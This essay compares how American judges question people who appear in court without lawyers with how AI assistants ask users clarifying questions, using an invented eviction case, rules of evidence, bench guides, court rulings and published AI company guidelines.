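# Neutral Questioning of People Without Lawyers, and Clarifying Questions from AI Assistants

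## What counts as a neutral question

A neutral question seeks information without suggesting an answer, a claim or the questioner's own opinion. Judges in the United States need such questions most when someone comes to court without a lawyer. This person, called a "self-represented litigant," "pro se litigant" or "unrepresented party," often does not know which facts matter in law, so the judge has to elicit them by asking. AI assistants face a similar difficulty when a novice makes a vague request. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question to learn what the user means or prefers. In both settings, the questioner tends to know more about the subject, and the person answering knows more about the facts. A badly worded question can therefore introduce something the person would never have brought up.

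### One hearing, five questions

In an invented eviction case, a tenant without a lawyer has just told the judge that her heater broke and that she then got an eviction notice. The landlord's lawyer has filed the petition, the written request that opens a case and contains the claims of the person bringing it. In it, the landlord asks for the apartment back because the tenant allegedly owes a month's rent.

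The judge does not yet know the full story. The heater failed in mid-November. The tenant told the building's caretaker on the stairs, and he promised to pass it on, but nobody came. She bought two electric heaters with part of the rent money. The notice arrived on December 9.

The judge wants to find out whether the landlord knew about the heater, and could ask in any of these ways:

| Type of question | How it works | Example |
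|---|---|---|
| Open | The person chooses what to say | "What happened with the heater?" |
| Closed but neutral | Limits the answer to yes or no, or to one fact, without favoring either answer | "Did you tell the landlord that the heater was broken?" |
| List of options | Limits the answer to the items on offer | "Did you report it by phone, by text, by letter, or not at all?" |
| With a presupposition | Takes for granted something the person has not said | "When did the landlord refuse to fix it?" |
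| Leading | Suggests the answer in its wording | "You told the landlord before the notice came, didn't you?" |

The open question gives the tenant the most room, and it suggests little to her beyond the idea that the heater matters, which she had raised herself. She can mention the caretaker and the electric heaters that explain the missing rent, neither of which the judge would have known to ask about. Lawyers call an account in the witness's own words and order narrative testimony. The risk is that the tenant leaves out every date, or spends her few minutes on how cold the bedroom was and never reaches the notice.

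The closed question is quick and neutrally worded, but here either answer misleads the judge. The literal answer is "No", because she told the caretaker, and this true answer points the judge to a false conclusion. If she thinks of the caretaker as acting for the landlord, she will say "Yes", and the judge will picture a phone call that never took place. A follow-up ("Did you tell anyone else?") would fix this, but only a judge who already suspects a gap will think to ask it.

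Lists help people who cannot tell what kind of answer the questioner wants, because recognizing an item is easier than coming up with one. But this list leaves out a chat on the stairs, so the tenant may settle for "not at all", or pick "by phone" because she once rang the landlord about something else. The judge can reduce this risk by adding four words, "or some other way".

The damage from the presupposition is harder to see. The tenant has never said that the landlord refused anything. To answer accurately, she would have to correct a judge, and many people will find it easier to supply a date. If she says "early December, I suppose", the judge's question will have put a refusal on the record that never happened.

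A "Yes" to the leading question is almost useless as evidence, because the tenant would probably have said it either way. In many states a landlord may not evict a tenant in retaliation for a complaint about repairs, so the order of events (complaint first, notice second) can be central to a defense. The question also gives her reason to think that the order matters and that this order helps her. Experiments on memory have found that the effects of leading questions can outlast the conversation, so she may go on to remember the events in that order.

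How much freedom a question gives the person answering is separate from how much it suggests. "Tell me about the landlord's refusal to fix the heater" is an open question, but it suggests the refusal as strongly as the closed version does. A yes-or-no question can be neutral, so advice to "ask open questions" is not enough to ensure neutrality.

### Why judges have to ask

American civil courts, which hear non-criminal disputes such as those over debts, housing and families, use an adversarial process. Each side's lawyer chooses the claims, calls the witnesses and questions them, and the judge decides based on what the two sides have presented. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional judge as a "passive umpire". Under that design, the tenant's lawyer would have learned about the caretaker weeks before the hearing and asked about him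 during it.

Most hearings no longer have the lawyers that this design needs. State courts handle 99% of all civil cases, according to Carpenter et al. (2018). The National Center for State Courts (2015), a research body that serves those courts, examined 925,344 civil cases, excluding family cases, that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. Where the courts had recorded who had a lawyer, both sides had one in only 24% of cases. Plaintiffs had lawyers in 92% of cases and defendants in 26%. In the higher trial courts, the share of cases with lawyers on both sides fell from about 95% in 1992 to 45% in 2012–13. The 1992 survey counted a party as represented if a lawyer had appeared at any point, which may exaggerate the fall, but hardly enough to account for all of it.

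Money accounts for much of this, because hiring a lawyer can cost a defendant more than losing the case. Half of the money judgments in the National Center for State Courts sample were for less than about $2,450. The same organization found that the median cost of taking a debt collection case through trial in Utah was $2,698 per side.

The newest official figures are at least as lopsided. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed from July 2025 through June 2026. In the county courts outside Denver, which mostly hear debt collection but also evictions, 17% of the parties who filed civil cases had no lawyer, compared with 96% of the parties who had to respond (174,580 of 181,523). Some of them may still hire one, since the count was taken in late July. In family cases, by contrast, roughly three-quarters of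 the parties on each side had no lawyer, and in 68% of cases nobody did.

If the judge in the eviction case stays passive, the landlord's lawyer will present the unpaid rent competently, while the tenant will mention only what occurs to her. Reformers have therefore urged judges to take over some of the fact-finding. American law has long had a model for this in Social Security disability hearings, where the judge has a duty to develop the claimant's case. No state imposes that duty on ordinary civil judges, though Carpenter and colleagues found that most states' ethics codes permit or encourage judges to give unrepresented parties some help.

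### What the rules of evidence cover

Under Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by U.S. Courts, lawyers should not ask a witness leading questions on direct examination (questioning by the side that called the witness) "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". Judges ordinarily allow leading questions on cross-examination, when the other side asks the questions. Rule 614(b) lets the judge question any witness, no matter who called the witness.

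These rules bind only federal courts, but states have similar ones. Michigan's version of Rule 611(c) differs from the federal text by one added sentence, according to the State Bar of Michigan. New York is more specific about the judge's role. The rule in the New York State Unified Court System's *Court Power to Call or Examine Witness* lets a judge ask questions in limited circumstances to clarify answers or "elicit significant facts", as long as the judge does not act as an advocate.

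The committee that drafted the federal rules left a lot to judgment. In its note, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rule 611* (2010), it explains that the suggestive power of leading questions is generally undesirable, but it lists accepted exceptions: hostile witnesses, children, adults who have trouble communicating, witnesses whose memory is exhausted, and undisputed preliminary matters, where a leading question like "You still live in apartment 4?" is harmless. The committee also let the judge decide whether a witness gives a free narrative or answers specific questions. Its note on questioning by judges, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rule 614* (2013), calls it an abuse when the judge "abandons his proper role and assumes that of advocate". The committee thought it impossible to write a rule for how a judge should question witnesses, or how much.

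This scheme fits poorly when a judge questions an unrepresented party. According to the textbook summary *§ 20.08 Key Points*, the law allows leading questions on cross-examination because the witness is presumably less open to suggestion from the other side. A judge is on neither side, but a tenant has strong reason to go along with the wording of the person who will decide whether she keeps her home, perhaps more than with her own lawyer's. By the rule's reasoning, judges should save leading questions to unrepresented parties for the exceptions that the committee listed.

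A judge's tone can also suggest an answer. The UNC School of Government's *Questioning by the Court* explains that North Carolina judges may not reveal an opinion on the facts in front of a jury, whether through questions, tone or demeanor. That restriction protects jurors, but 97% of the trials that the National Center for State Courts counted had no jury. In a trial without a jury, the person most likely to pick up the judge's opinion is the party answering the question.

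### Four ways a question shapes an answer

The five questions to the tenant differ in their wording, in what they presuppose and in the options they offer. A careful reader of the transcript could catch a fault in any of these. Suggestive wording, such as "didn't you?", is visible in the question itself. To catch a presupposition, the reader compares the question with what the person had said up to then. A bad list of options is harder to catch because the reader can see the list but has to imagine what is missing from it.

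A judge can still influence a case by choosing which topics to ask about, and this can't be seen in any single question. Suppose the judge asks the tenant only these questions: Is this your signature on the lease? How much is the rent? Did you pay it for December? Did you receive this notice, and on what date? Each question is closed and neutral, and she answers them all truthfully. The judge then rules for the landlord without having asked about the heater, which she mentioned in her first sentence. That omission may matter a great deal, because in many states a landlord must keep a rented home fit to live in, and a serious heating failure can reduce the rent the tenant owes.

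The judge in this version suggested no answer, but the questions followed the petition, which the landlord's lawyer had written as a story about unpaid rent. A neutrally worded question still steers when it rests on a one-sided framing, meaning a description of the problem that determines which facts and remedies seem relevant. Whoever supplies the framing has settled much of the case before anyone asks a question.

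There is a serious argument against judges looking for a tenant's defenses. Somebody has to decide what is relevant, hearings are short, and a judge who does this is doing the tenant's lawyer's job. The landlord paid for a lawyer and could fairly complain that the judge is giving the tenant a lawyer's help for free. If the judge asks whether the tenant complained about repairs before the notice came, even in the most neutral words, the tenant learns that a defense may exist.

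Staying silent does not restore the balance, though, because it leaves the landlord's framing in place. The disagreement is over whether a neutral judge should stick to what the parties have raised or cover whatever the law makes relevant, whichever side it helps. For this tenant the two views agree, since she brought up the heater herself. They differ when a tenant never mentions the heater because she doesn't see what it has to do with the rent. The second view seems better for her, since her silence comes from not knowing the law and the judge can't infer anything about the facts from it. A judge can weaken the charge of favoritism by asking about the condition of the home in every eviction case. Someone still has to pick the standard topics, but they can do it openly and before they know whom it will help.

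### The assistant's position

Suppose the tenant tells an AI assistant, a week before the hearing, that her landlord is evicting her, her heater is broken, and she needs a letter. If the assistant asks a clarifying question before writing, the same four influences apply. "Should the letter demand the repair or ask for more time to pay?" is polite and evenly worded, but it leaves out the possibility that she needs to file a written answer with the court before a deadline instead of sending a letter. "What has happened so far, and have you received any papers from a court?" would bring that out.

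The main difference is whom the questioner serves. A judge decides between two parties and owes fairness to both. An assistant usually serves one user, so it does not wrong the landlord by telling the user that the heater may give her a defense. A lawyer would tell her the same. An assistant therefore has much less reason than a judge to worry that its questions will make it an advocate.

An assistant's conversation with a tenant also has no opposing party present. If a judge's question presupposes a refusal that never happened, the landlord's lawyer can cross-examine or object, as Rule 614(c) expressly allows. If an assistant asks when the landlord refused to make the repair and the tenant accepts the premise, the refusal goes into the letter, and no one else in the conversation knows it is false. The mistake may surface only when the landlord's lawyer reads the letter, and it then damages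 the tenant's credibility. An assistant therefore has more freedom than a judge to raise topics, but at least as much reason to be careful about presuppositions.

The difference between judges and AI assistants is smaller in practice than in principle. A tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to know that she can object to a judge's question, so only the landlord's side can effectively check the judge's neutrality. In the Colorado family cases where neither party has a lawyer, a judge's lapse in neutrality may go as unnoticed as an assistant's.

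The assistant also has to ask what the person wants, which judges seldom need to do. Whether the tenant told the caretaker is a fact that no question can change. But she may not yet have decided whether she would rather stay in the apartment or leave with her deposit, and a question that offers two choices can either help her decide or determine her choice. There may be no earlier fact to check her answer against.

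Judges and AI assistants will increasingly question the same people. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that non-prisoners without lawyers filed 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, up from 11% five years earlier, and that the researchers who counted the cases attribute much of the rise to AI. Before a judge asks such a person an open question, an assistant may already have asked them several questions, and their answer to the judge may repeat wording from those questions.

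## What judges and AI assistants are told to ask

Codes of judicial conduct give American judges little help with questioning people without lawyers. The Massachusetts code, in force since 2016, lists seven things a judge may do for a party without a lawyer, one of which is to "ask neutral questions to elicit or clarify information". Court systems provide more detail, mostly as advice, in bench guides (handbooks for judges), bench cards of a page or two, hearing protocols and training courses. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, collects existing law and accepted practice in its *Judicial Guidelines for Civil Cases with Self-Represented Litigants* (2025), which separate what judges must do, should do and may do.

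AI companies publish comparable documents on how their models should behave, including when to ask questions. Court systems want judges to ask more than the "passive umpire" tradition taught them to, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly want their models to ask sparingly and get on with the task.

### Before the first question

Judges are advised to tell both sides, before asking anything, that questions are coming and why. The Massachusetts court asks judges to explain at the start that their questions do not assist either side and do not show what they think of the case. A January 2023 bench card from Illinois Courts makes much the same point. The Self-Represented Litigation Network's training course for judges, *Access to Justice for the Self Represented* (2013), has a module on getting facts that adds a "roadmap", in which the judge divides the hearing into basic segments so that the parties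 can follow which part of the story the judge wants at any moment.

The best reason for judges to explain so much is that parties interpret silence. The Judicial Council of California's *Handling Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2019) says that a party who gets little communication from a judge will look for other signs of the judge's attitude, such as a brief facial expression or the judge reading the file while the party speaks. So a judge who stays quiet to look neutral can seem cold or hostile. The council, which makes policy for California's courts, bases this on research in which people who thought a process was fair were more satisfied with the outcome, whether or not they won. That research is mostly about how parties feel, and a tenant can leave court satisfied even if the judge never asked a crucial question.

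The announcement may also reassure the landlord that a question about the heater doesn't mean the judge has taken the tenant's side, though the question still shows her that the heater matters.

By 2003, a committee of Minnesota's chief judges had proposed a protocol with a much longer preamble. Before asking questions, the judge explains how the hearing will run, what the petitioner (the person who brought the case) has to prove, and what kinds of evidence the court does and does not accept. The protocol includes scripts, mostly for cases in which someone asks for an order for protection against an abuser.

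One part of the preamble clearly helps people answer. The judge warns the petitioner that the court will ignore what she wrote in the petition and consider only the evidence she presents that day. Without this warning, someone who had put everything in the petition would reasonably assume the judge already knew it and might leave out the worst incident.

Other parts could distort the answers. The judge defines domestic abuse, which covers physical harm and being "reasonably in fear of physical harm", and later asks the petitioner why she needs the order, when the petitioner already knows which words count. This is hard to call unfair, because the other side hears the same definition and lawyers routinely explain the law to clients before they testify. But an answer that closely follows the definition is weaker evidence than the same answer given before she heard it.

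A judge could reduce the problem by hearing the story first and explaining the law afterwards, but the hearing would be longer and more rambling. The Massachusetts court prefers that judges explain the law first. It tells them to help parties understand the issues at the start, and says they should, and sometimes must, set out the elements of each side's claims and defenses (the facts a party has to prove). It suggests using the same plain language that judges use with juries.

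The explanation of hearsay could do more damage. In the Minnesota script, the judge defines hearsay as a statement by someone who is not in court as a witness, and gives it as an example of evidence the court can't consider. Suppose the tenant with the broken heater hears this. She told the caretaker about the heater and he promised to pass it on, but he is not in court. If she follows the script, she will keep quiet about his promise, which is her best evidence that the landlord's side knew. Yet under the federal rules, and similar rules in many states, a statement by the landlord's employee about a matter within his job is not hearsay when the tenant uses it against the landlord.

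Under California's advice, the judge would hear about the caretaker. The Judicial Council tells judges that evidence generally comes in if nobody objects, and that a person's story often contains the facts that make it admissible. The judge can then decide how much weight to give each part and explain this in the ruling. California judges still can't ignore the rules of evidence, and the council stresses that they must protect privileged matters, such as a conversation with a lawyer, which a party may not know she can keep private. For most other things, it seems better to let her speak first and weigh her testimony afterward, since a judge can't consider what she never got to say.

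### From the whole story to the missing fact

The Minnesota protocol tells judges to ask for general information "to avoid the appearance of advocacy". The sample wording is "Tell me why you believe you need an order for protection." The judge then invites the petitioner to describe any specific incidents, starting with the most recent, including when and where each one happened and who was present.

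Open questions tend to produce stories without dates, and this one usefully asks for dates without suggesting any. Its opening words, "Why you believe you need", work less well because they ask for reasons, so they will bring out opinions and fears along with events. In an eviction case, the equivalent ("Tell me why you believe you should be able to stay") might well get an answer about the children's school. "What happened before you got the notice?" is more likely to bring up the heater. Starting with the latest incident suits a court that has to judge present danger, but a dispute that built up over a month is easier to describe from the beginning.

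Judges then have to let the person finish. When neither side has a lawyer and there is no jury, the Massachusetts court recommends narrative testimony and suggests giving each party a set time to tell the relevant facts without interruption from the other, with the judge asking questions as needed. This is harder when the other side has a lawyer, because every objection interrupts the story, and a tenant who loses her place may skip what she was about to say. The court asks judges to handle objections without impeding her testimony, while still being fair to the represented side. A judge may also require the lawyer to explain an objection in detail so that the tenant can fix the problem.

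After hearing the person's story, the judge asks narrower questions, one topic at a time. California's Judicial Council suggests breaking the case into steps and explaining what information each step needs. In a request to change child support, for instance, the judge might decide whether the court has the power to rule, then whether a parent's income has changed, and then what the new payment should be. Each step can have its own open question ("What has happened to your income since the last order?"), which keeps the answer on the subject without hinting at a figure. Because the steps come from the law, a fact that fits none of them may be left out. The judge can partly make up for this by asking at the end what else the court should know.

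Sometimes the judge needs only one fact. *Reaching Out or Overreaching* (Gray, 2005) repeats a story told by a former chief justice of Florida. A woman without a lawyer asked for a divorce that her husband had not contested. She offered no evidence that the court had jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to hear her case, so the judge turned her down and told her to see a lawyer. She left in tears. In the next case, a lawyer left out the same evidence. The judge pointed this out, the lawyer asked his client how long she had lived in the county, and the judge granted the divorce. Realizing what he had done, the judge sent his bailiff to find the first woman. He then put her under oath, asked her the same question and granted her divorce too.

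An open question would have been useless there. The judge needed a length of time, and "How long have you lived in the county?" doesn't suggest an answer. Gray, who directed the judicial ethics center of the American Judicature Society, a court reform group, approves of questions that clarify testimony or fill a gap in the evidence that would probably lead to a decision on something other than the merits. She argues that clarifying questions don't unfairly disadvantage the represented side, since they only remove the advantage of facing an opponent who couldn't explain herself. This is convincing for the divorce, where nobody disputed the missing fact. In the eviction case, though, a gap-filling question about the heater could decide who wins.

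Documents cause a similar gap. A tenant may mention a text message and assume the judge will consider it, without asking the court to admit it. The Judicial Council tells judges that they may explain the process and ask whether the tenant wants the message considered. In Massachusetts, a judge may not refuse to look at evidence just because it is on a phone and the tenant has no suitable copy.

Plain wording matters as much as neutral wording. Under the Massachusetts court system's readability guidelines, staff should assume that people read English at a fifth-grade level or below, and the Supreme Judicial Court recommends following the guidelines' suggestions in speech too. "Did you tender the rent?" is neutral, but a tenant who doesn't know that "tender" means "offer to pay" may say no when the true answer is yes.

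Judges should also check that the person has understood them. Under the Minnesota protocol, the judge asks both parties whether they understand the process, but nearly everybody says yes to that kind of question, especially in front of a judge. Illinois Courts has a better idea, which is to ask people to summarize what happened and what they need to do next. Its bench card also advises judges to ask people "what questions they have". That wording presupposes that they have some, but here the presupposition is useful because it makes confusion sound normal, and somebody who has no questions loses nothing by saying so. Judges may need to have their own understanding checked as much as the parties do. *Familiarity Breeds Comfort*, from IAALS, a research institute in Denver that studies the legal system, warns that judges who feel comfortable with unrepresented parties don't necessarily understand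 what those parties think and feel in court.

### Both sides, and the judge's face

The Judicial Council wants judges to be evenhanded with both sides when they question and explain. In the eviction case, a judge who asks the tenant "What happened with the heater?" can also ask the landlord what he knew about the heater and when. The question to the tenant will help more, because nobody but the judge will ask it, while the landlord's lawyer has probably already covered the other. Asking both sides protects the appearance of neutrality and gives the landlord a fair chance to reply, but it does little else.

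The Massachusetts court, relying on the state's case law, says that a judge may question witnesses even if the answers strengthen one party's case, as long as the questioning is not partisan or biased and does not show that the judge believes one side. On this view, neutrality depends on how the judge asks, and a neutral question can still decide the case.

The judge's manner therefore matters a lot, and advice to be warm can conflict with the need to appear neutral. Illinois Courts encourages judges to smile, make eye contact, nod and greet every party by name, partly because many unrepresented people say they feel ignored when judges seem friendly only with the lawyers. But a nod while the tenant is describing her unheated bedroom could mean "go on" or "I agree", and the landlord can't tell which. Greeting everyone the same way is safer than reacting to the content of an answer, and a judge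 who nods at one side's testimony should at least nod at the other's.

### How far a judge should go

Not everyone wants judges to ask this much. Gray quotes a federal appeals judge who wrote in 1981 that he was unhappy to play Scrooge. But he knew of "no principled way to stop" once courts began to make rules more favorable to people without lawyers, and he worried about giving people an incentive to do without one. Another objection, a common saying among judges, is that their job is to call balls and strikes, not to throw the pitches.

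Indiana's judicial ethics commission took a middle position in 1997. It criticized judges who are so strict in the name of neutrality that they compromise fairness, courtesy and efficiency, and it told them not to deny relief over a minor gap in someone's papers or presentation. But it limited this to cases without an opponent, such as name changes. It did not think judges had to make any effort for one person that might disadvantage another.

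California goes well beyond that. The Judicial Council argues that judges who don't ask questions risk applying the wrong law, or applying the right law wrongly, because they don't have the facts. It adds that it knows of no reported case in which a court reversed a decision, or a disciplinary body punished a judge, merely for taking part in fact-finding without prejudice to either side. (The rulings that do set limits are mostly about other conduct.)

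The two positions rest on different ideas of what counts as a disadvantage. Indiana's commission was right to keep its advice away from contested cases if the landlord is worse off whenever the tenant's evidence comes out. But California's position is stronger on the facts, since a party has no right to win just because the other side can't explain what happened, and the landlord's lawyer can still cross-examine the tenant, object and argue.

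The worry about incentives also seems weak. According to the Judicial Council, nearly 70% of the 450,000 people who use California's court self-help programs each year earn less than $2,000 a month, so a judge's helpful questions are unlikely to be the reason they don't hire a lawyer. *Ensuring the Right to Be Heard*, a 2019 IAALS guide for trial judges, reports that most civil and family cases now involve somebody without a lawyer, so what the 1981 judge saw as special treatment would apply to the typical case.

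England and Canada are closer to California than to the Scrooge position. In England and Wales, Rule 3.1A of the Civil Procedure Rules lets a judge ask an unrepresented party which matters a witness could speak about or should be cross-examined on, and then put suitable questions to the witness. Because the judge words the questions, the tenant would not have to invent a cross-examination of the caretaker on the spot. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Statement of Principles on Self-represented Litigants and Accused Persons* (2006) lists steps a judge may take, depending on the circumstances, including giving information about the law, changing the order of the evidence and questioning witnesses.

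### The party's own strategy

Even supporters of active judges accept that a judge may help a party carry out her own strategy but may not suggest a different or better one. American guidance has held this since at least 2003. The party decides which witnesses to call, which arguments to make and what further evidence to look for. Gray classes helping someone present her case "as the litigant has conceived it" as legal information, which judges may give, rather than legal advice, which they may not.

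The Massachusetts court has a rule of thumb for telling the two apart. Judges and court staff can answer questions that contain "Can I?" or "How do I?" but not "Should I?". They can describe a person's options, but they can't recommend one or tell the person what to say in court. In its guidance on jury trials, the court adds that judges can't help with the substance of a party's claims, defenses or strategies. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) has since quoted that sentence in a ruling.

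There are good reasons for the limit besides appearances. A tenant may have a plan the judge doesn't know about, such as getting a reference from the landlord and two more weeks rather than fighting over the heater. And a judge who recommends an argument must then decide whether it succeeds, which is awkward for someone trying to be objective.

The limit works well for someone with a plan. If the tenant says she wants to show photographs of the heater, the judge can explain how. But if she doesn't know that the heater affects the rent, she may only say that she is sorry she fell behind and can pay by the fifteenth. If that counts as her strategy, a judge who takes the limit literally can only help her present it, and the landlord wins even though the judge followed the guidance.

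Other parts of the guidance make this outcome less likely, including the rule that judges should read unrepresented people's filings generously. As Gray describes it, a judge should recognize an obvious defense that the alleged facts suggest, even if the person never names it. So the tenant needs to know the facts, but not that they amount to a defense.

Another is the duty to follow up on hints. The Massachusetts court tells judges that they sometimes have to ask more questions. Its main example is a public housing tenant who mentioned domestic violence as a possible reason for missed payments, which required the judge to find out whether federal law protected her from eviction.

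Both of these depend on the tenant saying something, and what she says depends on the first question. If the judge opens with "Did you pay the December rent?", she will say no, and the judge will have nothing to follow up. If the judge asks "How did you come to miss the rent?", which assumes only what she has already admitted, she may well say that she spent part of it on electric heaters. The judge can then ask why she needed them. An open question therefore makes her account more accurate and also lets the judge do more to help her, because it brings out the facts that the other rules apply to.

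But even then, a person may leave out the heater, and the only remedy is an explanation of the law that doesn't depend on what she has said. In the 2019 guide, IAALS argues that both parties need to know what they have to prove, how strongly they have to prove it and which affirmative defenses are available. (An affirmative defense is a reason for the defendant to win, in whole or in part, even if the plaintiff's claim is true.) IAALS believes that explaining this at the start makes a just outcome significantly more likely. In eviction cases, a judge who asks every tenant about the condition of the home could first explain that a serious unrepaired defect may reduce the rent.

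This formally respects the limit, since the judge has described an option without recommending it. For a tenant with one available defense and a home to lose, hearing about the defense mostly amounts to a recommendation, though the choice is still hers. But if judges didn't mention such defenses, two tenants with identical broken heaters would get different results because only one of them happened to mention the problem. The landlord in these cases stands to lose only rent he was not legally owed. I can see why he would object, but not why the court should give his objection much weight.

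### What AI companies tell their assistants

An AI assistant does not have to be neutral between its user and her landlord, so the "own strategy" limit does not apply to it. Its makers worry more about wasting the user's time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company's models should behave. In the 2025 versions, a model in a live conversation should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions so that the user can correct them, and mention what further information would help. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt with confidence. If the output goes to a program with no person present, the model should lean even further toward answering, because an unexpected question could break the process.

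Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and should pay attention to the goal behind them. On long tasks that Claude carries out on its own, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action, such as deleting data.

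These rules suit a programmer who knows what she wants and will notice a wrong assumption, but they suit the tenant less well. Her request for a letter is clear enough to act on, and nothing in it suggests that she may have a court deadline. Under OpenAI's test the assistant should ask, because she could lose her apartment if she misses the deadline, but it will apply the test correctly only if it already suspects there is one. Judges who wait for a hint before asking have the same problem.

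Attempting the task first also has a risk that the test leaves out. Suppose the assistant writes that the landlord "refused to repair the heater" and notes below the letter that it assumed a refusal. A careful user will correct the claim if it is wrong, but a tired one may sign the letter because it sounds right. The draft then works like a leading question, and probably a stronger one, because accepting it is easier than rewriting a paragraph. Stating the assumption helps, but it would help more above the letter.

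Products differ in how they ask questions. In ordinary chat, the user can type any answer. OpenAI built ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can spend many minutes compiling a report, to ask about the user's needs before it starts, when its direction is still easy to change. Anthropic's documentation for developers building agents on Claude describes a tool for asking users structured questions. Each call can contain up to four questions, with two to four ready-made options each. The documentation advises developers to add a free-text "Other" choice, because the options won't always cover what the user wants.

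That "Other" works like adding "or some other way" to a judge's list. Options are quick, and they work well when the user understands them, as a programmer does when choosing between two databases. Bench guides instead tell judges to start with the person's own account, because unrepresented parties often don't know what the options mean. A tenant who has never heard of filing an answer with the court is unlikely to type it under "Other".

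Both companies have strict rules against steering people's opinions. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing their own agenda, including through selective emphasis or leaving out relevant viewpoints. Anthropic forbids manipulation and wants Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. The companies wrote these rules mainly with persuasion in mind. But a clarifying question that leaves out an option or rests on an untested premise can steer someone even when the model has no agenda, and the bench guides give more specific advice on keeping questions neutral.

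### Where the two sets of advice part

| Point | Judges | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | When the court lacks facts that it needs for a decision | When a wrong guess would cost too much or the request is too unclear |
| Otherwise | Decide on the evidence | Attempt the task and state assumptions |
| Usual form | An open question, then topics, then single facts | Free text in chat; some tools offer options plus "Other" |
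| Finding facts without asking | Not outside the courtroom | Often possible, in the user's files or online |
| Suggesting a better plan | Not allowed | Allowed, and often helpful |
| Steering | No sign of an opinion on the case, in words or manner | No hidden agenda and no manipulation |

The row on finding facts partly explains why judges and assistants should differ in how often they ask. The Judicial Council recounts that California removed one judge from office partly because he had visited an auto dealer's parts manager during a trial to compare a light lens with the evidence. A judge who wants to know something must therefore ask someone in the courtroom. An assistant with access to the tenant's lease can look up the repair clause, and asking her about it would be annoying. But the lease doesn't record what she said to the caretaker. It makes sense for the assistant to look up whatever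 exists in writing and ask her about what only she knows.

Judges and assistants also explain their questions for different reasons. A judge explains that asking implies no opinion, and avoids saying which answer would help. An assistant can openly give its reason for asking, as in "I'm asking about court papers because you may have a deadline." That explanation does no harm, since the tenant has every reason to answer correctly. But if the assistant asks, "Did you complain before you got the notice? If you did, you may have a defense," the tenant learns which answer would help her, and no landlord's lawyer is there to test it. The assistant can avoid this by first asking what happened and when, then explaining why the order of events matters.

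## Court rulings on judges who question unrepresented parties

Appeals courts and disciplinary bodies review a judge's questions after the fact, and they give trial judges a lot of room. *Simon v. United States* describes that freedom especially broadly, though it was a criminal case in which the defendant had a lawyer. Dr. S. M. E. Simon, a West Virginia physician, listed assets of $684.62 when he filed for bankruptcy, and a jury found that he had concealed property, most of it real estate worth about $65,000. On appeal, he complained that the trial judge had questioned witnesses to bring out the facts. Dobie (1941), writing for the federal appeals court, replied that the judge should have done exactly that. Dobie added that a trial judge is not an umpire or "a moderator at a town meeting", and that neither side can complain if the facts a judge brings out help the other.

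Dobie worried that jurors would get lost in the checks, deposit slips and bank ledgers, which is not a concern when a judge decides alone. Gray still argues that if judges may question witnesses in a criminal trial, where a hint of partiality could sway the jury, they may surely do so in a civil case without one. That seems right about juries, but Simon had a lawyer who could object to unfair questions, and an unrepresented party has nobody to do that.

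*Paulding-Putnam Cooperative v. Kuhlman* is closer to the usual situation. Contractors digging a swimming pool for Kevin and Joan Kuhlman cut the electric wires in their yard. The electric company spliced two breaks, and the contractors later covered the area with a concrete patio. Months later, part of the Kuhlmans' power failed. The company sued them for a $471.43 repair bill, and they sued for the $1,078.47 they spent moving their meter. The company had a lawyer and the Kuhlmans didn't.

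The judge asked the company's lineman whether he had checked the rest of the line for damage, and he said no. "Even though some of it was exposed?" the judge asked. "Right," the lineman said. The judge then ruled for the Kuhlmans because the company had not adequately checked the rest of the wire.

The first question is closed but neutral. The second suggests its answer and sounds like a reproach. Asking Mrs. Kuhlman a question like that would have been risky, but the lineman worked for the company and had every reason to disagree if he could, so his "Right" is fairly good evidence. A lawyer for the Kuhlmans would probably have asked the same thing on cross-examination.

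The company complained about how the judge had questioned Mr. Kuhlman and the contractor. Hadley (1997), in *Paulding-Putnam Cooperative, Inc. v. Kuhlman*, found nothing improper, since the questions merely helped the judge reach a correct decision. But the company had not objected at trial, so the appeals court reviewed only for plain error, a mistake that causes a manifest injustice. One appeals judge dissented because the contractor was the trial judge's client and had built the judge's pool, not because of the questions.

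### The tenant who never named a value

Neither ruling settles what a judge should do when an unrepresented party leaves out something the law requires. *Webster v. Farmer* (1987), a small-claims case from Oswego, New York, addresses that question more directly than most. A tenant's kitchen roof had leaked, but after the landlord hired a repairman it held through several rains, so the tenant moved many of his belongings into the kitchen the night before he left. The wind apparently blew a cover off the roof that night, and water soaked his stove, dresser, camera, clothes and other things.

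The tenant proved nearly all of his case. Under New York law the landlord was liable regardless of fault, and nobody disputed that the belongings were ruined. The tenant told the court he had paid $2,533.56 for them and asked for $1,500, the most the court could award. But he apparently never said what they were worth just before the water damaged them. The landlord's lawyer asked the judge, Klinger, to dismiss the case or award $1. Klinger observed that nobody had asked the tenant what the belongings were worth at that point.

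He thought the lawyer's argument had merit. He read the precedents, most of them about stolen goods, as barring damages unless the owner made some statement about the value on the day. But he also thought a $1 award would be a travesty. He doubted that even one unrepresented plaintiff in a hundred would know what to say, and compared the requirement to Groucho Marx's old quiz show, where contestants won a prize for saying the "magic words".

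New York's small-claims law required the judge to follow the substantive law, the rules on who owes what, but not the rules of procedure. The rule against reopening a case after the close of evidence is procedural, so he ordered another hearing without ruling for or against the tenant. At that hearing, both sides could offer evidence on what each item had been worth just before the damage and whether the damage was total.

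Klinger also said that judges in small-claims cases must direct unrepresented claimants to the "precise questions" that they must answer to win under the case law. He limited this help to what is reasonably necessary to prevent obvious injustice and warned judges not to act as a party's attorney to "even up the score".

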